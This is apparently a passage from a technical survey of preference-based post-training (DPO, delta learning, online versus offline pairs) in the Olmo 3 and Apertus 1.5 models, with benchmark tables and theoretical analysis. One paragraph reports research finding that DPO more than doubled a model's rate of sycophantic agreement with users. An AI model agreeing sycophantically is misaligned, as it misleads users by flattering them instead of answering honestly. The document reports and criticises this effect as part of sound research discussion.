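Suppose the student is right 80 percent of the time and the teachers 70 and 60 percent, with all three errors perpendicular. If the student's vector has length 1, its accuracy peaks at only 80.2 percent, after it moves by about 8 percent of the difference between the teachers' unit vectors. Moving twice that far erases the gain, and moving by the whole difference lowers accuracy to 71 percent. If the teachers' errors pointed in the same direction, they would mostly cancel, and the student could reach 87 percent. This would be a reason to take both responses from one model family, as Geng and colleagues did. However, the Tülu 3 data, which mix families, gave about the result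 that their quality difference would predict.

The theorem shows how two weak teachers can improve a stronger student, and why training has to stop in time. It does not cover DPO, because the loss it analyzes has no reference model and does not reduce the weight of pairs that the student already ranks correctly. The theorem also does not explain why the benefit levels off at 0.55.

### Olmo 3

Ai2 used delta learning in its next family of models. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues describe Think models, which reason at length before answering, and Instruct models, which answer directly. Both kinds come in 7- and 32-billion-parameter sizes and go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR in that order. For the Think models, Qwen3 32B generated the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones.

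A development version of the 7-billion-parameter Think model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks before DPO. Further supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. This supports the value of the contrast between chosen and rejected responses, but the data was not weak, because Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses, averaged 83.2. Geng and colleagues had found that supervised fine-tuning helps when a stronger model writes the responses, but here it lowered the average. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the responses were worse than the examples the model had already been trained on.

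For the Instruct model, they compared several sources of preference data. The table gives averages over nine benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter development model.

| Preference data for DPO | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous generation, OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Updated version of that method, with newer models and a newer GPT judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models added | 56.3 |
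| The same, with the lowest-scoring response always rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B preferred to Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 pairs and GPT-judged pairs together | 60.4 |

Better models and a better judge brought no gain until the team deliberately made the rejected responses worse. Combining the two kinds of pairs raised the result by 2.8 points over Qwen3 pairs alone, but more than two-thirds of that gain came from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9.

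These benchmarks missed an increase in sycophancy. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO more than doubled the rate at which the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users, and the increase persisted through RLVR. The rate was higher after training on Qwen3 pairs alone than on GPT-judged pairs alone. A recipe chosen by benchmark averages can therefore include choices with harmful effects that the benchmarks don't measure.

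Ettinger and colleagues also tested whether the Think model needs DPO before RLVR. The supervised model averaged 70.1 on the ten benchmarks. RLVR alone raised this to 71.9, DPO alone to 72.7, and DPO followed by RLVR to 74.1. Each figure comes from a single run. The DPO model was more likely to solve a competition problem at least once in up to 32 attempts, which may have given reinforcement learning more correct answers to learn from.

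Choosing data for the Instruct model also required judgment about what users want. In a fifth of the unfiltered Qwen3 pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one, and models trained on such data became wordy. The team limited the difference to 100 tokens in chat and multi-turn data. This lowered mathematics scores after DPO but produced a better final model after RLVR. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit during reinforcement learning. They also tuned the number of pairs, because scores on some benchmarks fell after about 75,000 to 100,000.

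Other choices have less direct support. The team dropped the KL penalty, citing common practice, and took several other changes to GRPO from earlier papers. Ettinger and colleagues say that reinforcement learning runs were too expensive for them to test every choice, and that they tried new algorithms mainly on mathematics. The supervised checkpoint for the Think models is a weighted average of two models trained with different learning rates, an approach they describe as exploratory.

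### Apertus 1.5

A Swiss group led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing center reversed the order of the last two stages. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes models with 8 and 70 billion parameters trained with supervised fine-tuning, then RLVR, then DPO.

Xu and colleagues took the idea of a large quality difference between chosen and rejected responses further than Ai2 did. For offline DPO, 24 models with 0.5 to 675 billion parameters answered every prompt, and a Qwen3 judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. The best answer became the chosen response (4.9 on average) and the worst became the rejected one (1.1 on average). The judge model had also generated 21.6 percent of the chosen responses, so Xu and colleagues cannot rule out that its scores were biased toward its own answers.

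Experiments on the earlier Apertus 1.0 model with 8 billion parameters determined the choice of loss. The best of 60 settings for standard DPO raised the benchmark average by 4.1 points, and the best setting for the length-normalized loss raised it by 5.5. The best β was 0.05 for standard DPO and 25 for the length-normalized loss, which are equivalent for a 500-token response. The larger gain therefore probably comes from how the normalized loss treats responses of different lengths, rather than from a much stronger or weaker penalty overall.

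For online DPO, a judge picked the best and worst of the policy's responses to each prompt. The table compares online and offline DPO, both starting from a supervised version of Apertus 1.5 8B. The team used the development benchmarks, but not the others, to make decisions.

| Training | Development benchmarks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 49.3% |
| Offline DPO | 54.0% | 50.8% |
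| Online DPO | 54.6% | 52.0% |
| Offline, then online DPO | 55.4% | 53.5% |
| Offline and online pairs in each batch | 55.5% | 53.8% |

The released 8-billion-parameter model nevertheless used only online DPO, starting from the RLVR checkpoint. The ablation started from a supervised checkpoint, so its result may not apply to the final recipe. With the 70-billion-parameter model, online DPO alone produced short, brittle responses, so the team had to run offline DPO first.

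On-policy responses made a large difference on IFEval, a test of instruction following. The supervised 8-billion-parameter model scored 80.2 percent. Offline DPO left this almost unchanged at 80.0, online DPO raised it to 86.1, and RLVR raised it to 85.8. RLVR followed by online DPO reached 89.6. Neither this comparison nor the one for Olmo 3 includes the reverse order, so they show that both stages help but not which should come first.

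### How far theory accounts for the choices

| Choice | Relation to theory |
|---|---|
| On-policy rather than borrowed responses | Different theories make opposite predictions |
| Length-normalized loss | Partly explained afterward |
| Added likelihood term | Explained afterward |
| DPO before reinforcement learning | No account of why order should matter |
| Model merging | No account for supervised checkpoints |

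The theorem by Swamy and colleagues implies that online training should have no advantage over offline training under ideal conditions, while the coverage theory of Song and colleagues favors online training. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, adds a practical argument for online training: if a model makes its important errors only when it continues its own text, training on comparisons between other models' responses may not correct them.

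Olmo 3 improved when trained on responses from Qwen3 models, which is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' finding that a large quality difference did not help when both responses were unlike the policy's own. The squeezing effect is also a reason to avoid rejected responses that the policy would almost never write. These could include responses from a very weak model, though poor answers can still be fluent and fairly likely under the policy. Delta learning offers an explanation for the improvement, but Geng and colleagues developed it after seeing that training on pairs of weak responses worked.

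Dividing by length does not follow from the DPO derivation. One can almost recover it by replacing the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with the average of (β/|y|) log(π/π_ref), which penalizes a given total shift less in a long response. The optimal policy then satisfies

r = (β/|y|) ( log(π/π_ref) + 1 ) + a constant for each prompt

so the length-normalized loss leaves out only β/|y_c| − β/|y_r|. For β = 25 and responses of 500 and 250 tokens, this is −0.05. The calculation identifies a goal that the loss roughly serves, but gives no reason to prefer that goal. Because normalization can also worsen likelihood displacement, the gain in the Apertus experiment is not what the theory of displacement would lead one to expect.

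The likelihood term has better support. Pang and colleagues showed experimentally that it helps, and Razin and colleagues later explained how it counteracts displacement. Their work also makes Meta's reason for masking formatting tokens more plausible, since training on a token in one response can change its probability in the other.

In the idealized theory, the order of the stages has no effect. Suppose DPO and reinforcement learning both reach their exact optimum, each with a KL penalty toward the model it starts from. Then one stage multiplies the policy by exp(r_1/β_1) and the other by exp(r_2/β_2), and the product is the same in either order. If order matters in practice, the cause must be incomplete training, the limits of the network or a missing penalty. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, so the calculation does not apply to it even in principle.

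A similar calculation partly justifies merging models after DPO. If two policies are optimal for different rewards, with the same reference model and β, averaging their log-probabilities and renormalizing gives the optimal policy for the average reward. Averaging the networks' weights only approximates this, and only when the two networks are close together. The argument does not apply to the merged Olmo 3 checkpoint, which came from supervised fine-tuning, where there is no reward to average.

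### Whether recipes transfer

The argument for treating recipes as reliable engineering knowledge is that some of their ideas have worked for more than one model or team. Geng and colleagues' recipe raised the benchmark average of OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter supervised model from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for OLMo 2's own preference data. Ai2 then used the recipe for Olmo 3, and the Apertus team found large quality differences useful with a different base model and a different order of stages. Xu and colleagues also reused their offline DPO settings from Apertus 1.0 for Apertus 1.5. When they tested a learning rate five times as high on an intermediate version of the newer model, the averages changed by at most 0.1 points. On this view, the lack of a theory is no reason to distrust a repeatable result, and an explanation can come later, as it did for the likelihood term.

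The opposing view is that developers have fitted these recipes to particular base models and benchmarks. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) finds that DPO settings do not reliably transfer between model sizes or preference datasets. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 needed significantly higher learning rates than the Tülu 3 recipe used for Llama 3.1. Data methods can stop working too, as Ai2 found when it updated the OLMo 2 method with stronger models.

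*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares eight algorithms and 20 variants of DPO in about 240 runs. The best algorithm depended on the model's size, the task and even how strictly the test matched answers. Changing the DPO loss affected results by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 for the type of training and 50 for model size. These runs used only Qwen 2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters and synthetic preferences, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Still, the 1.4-point advantage of length normalization in the Apertus experiment is small enough that it could disappear with another model.

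Small experiments can still narrow the options. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested seven data recipes found with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a 7-billion-parameter one. Recipes that did well on the smaller model generally remained competitive, but the third-best fell to fifth. Overall, the evidence supports reusing a general idea, such as a clear quality difference, more than copying a learning rate or choosing a loss because it won narrowly.

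The Apertus results also hint at how much a recipe depends on the benchmarks used to develop it. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the DPO stage raised the average by 5.9 points on the development benchmarks but only 0.7 on the held-out ones. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gains were 5.5 and 2.4 points. One possible reason is overfitting to the development benchmarks. Another is that the six held-out benchmarks do not test chat or tool use, where DPO brought above-average gains on the development benchmarks.

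When a training method works on one model but appears to fail on another, the cause can also be a programming error. The Apertus team gave its smaller model a final stage of training on feedback based on a published charter of values. The same stage made the larger model worse at mathematics, so the team released that model without it. Xu and colleagues later traced the problem to inconsistent tokenizer settings between two training runs. Correcting the settings made training stable, and agreement with the charter improved by 2.4 percent.
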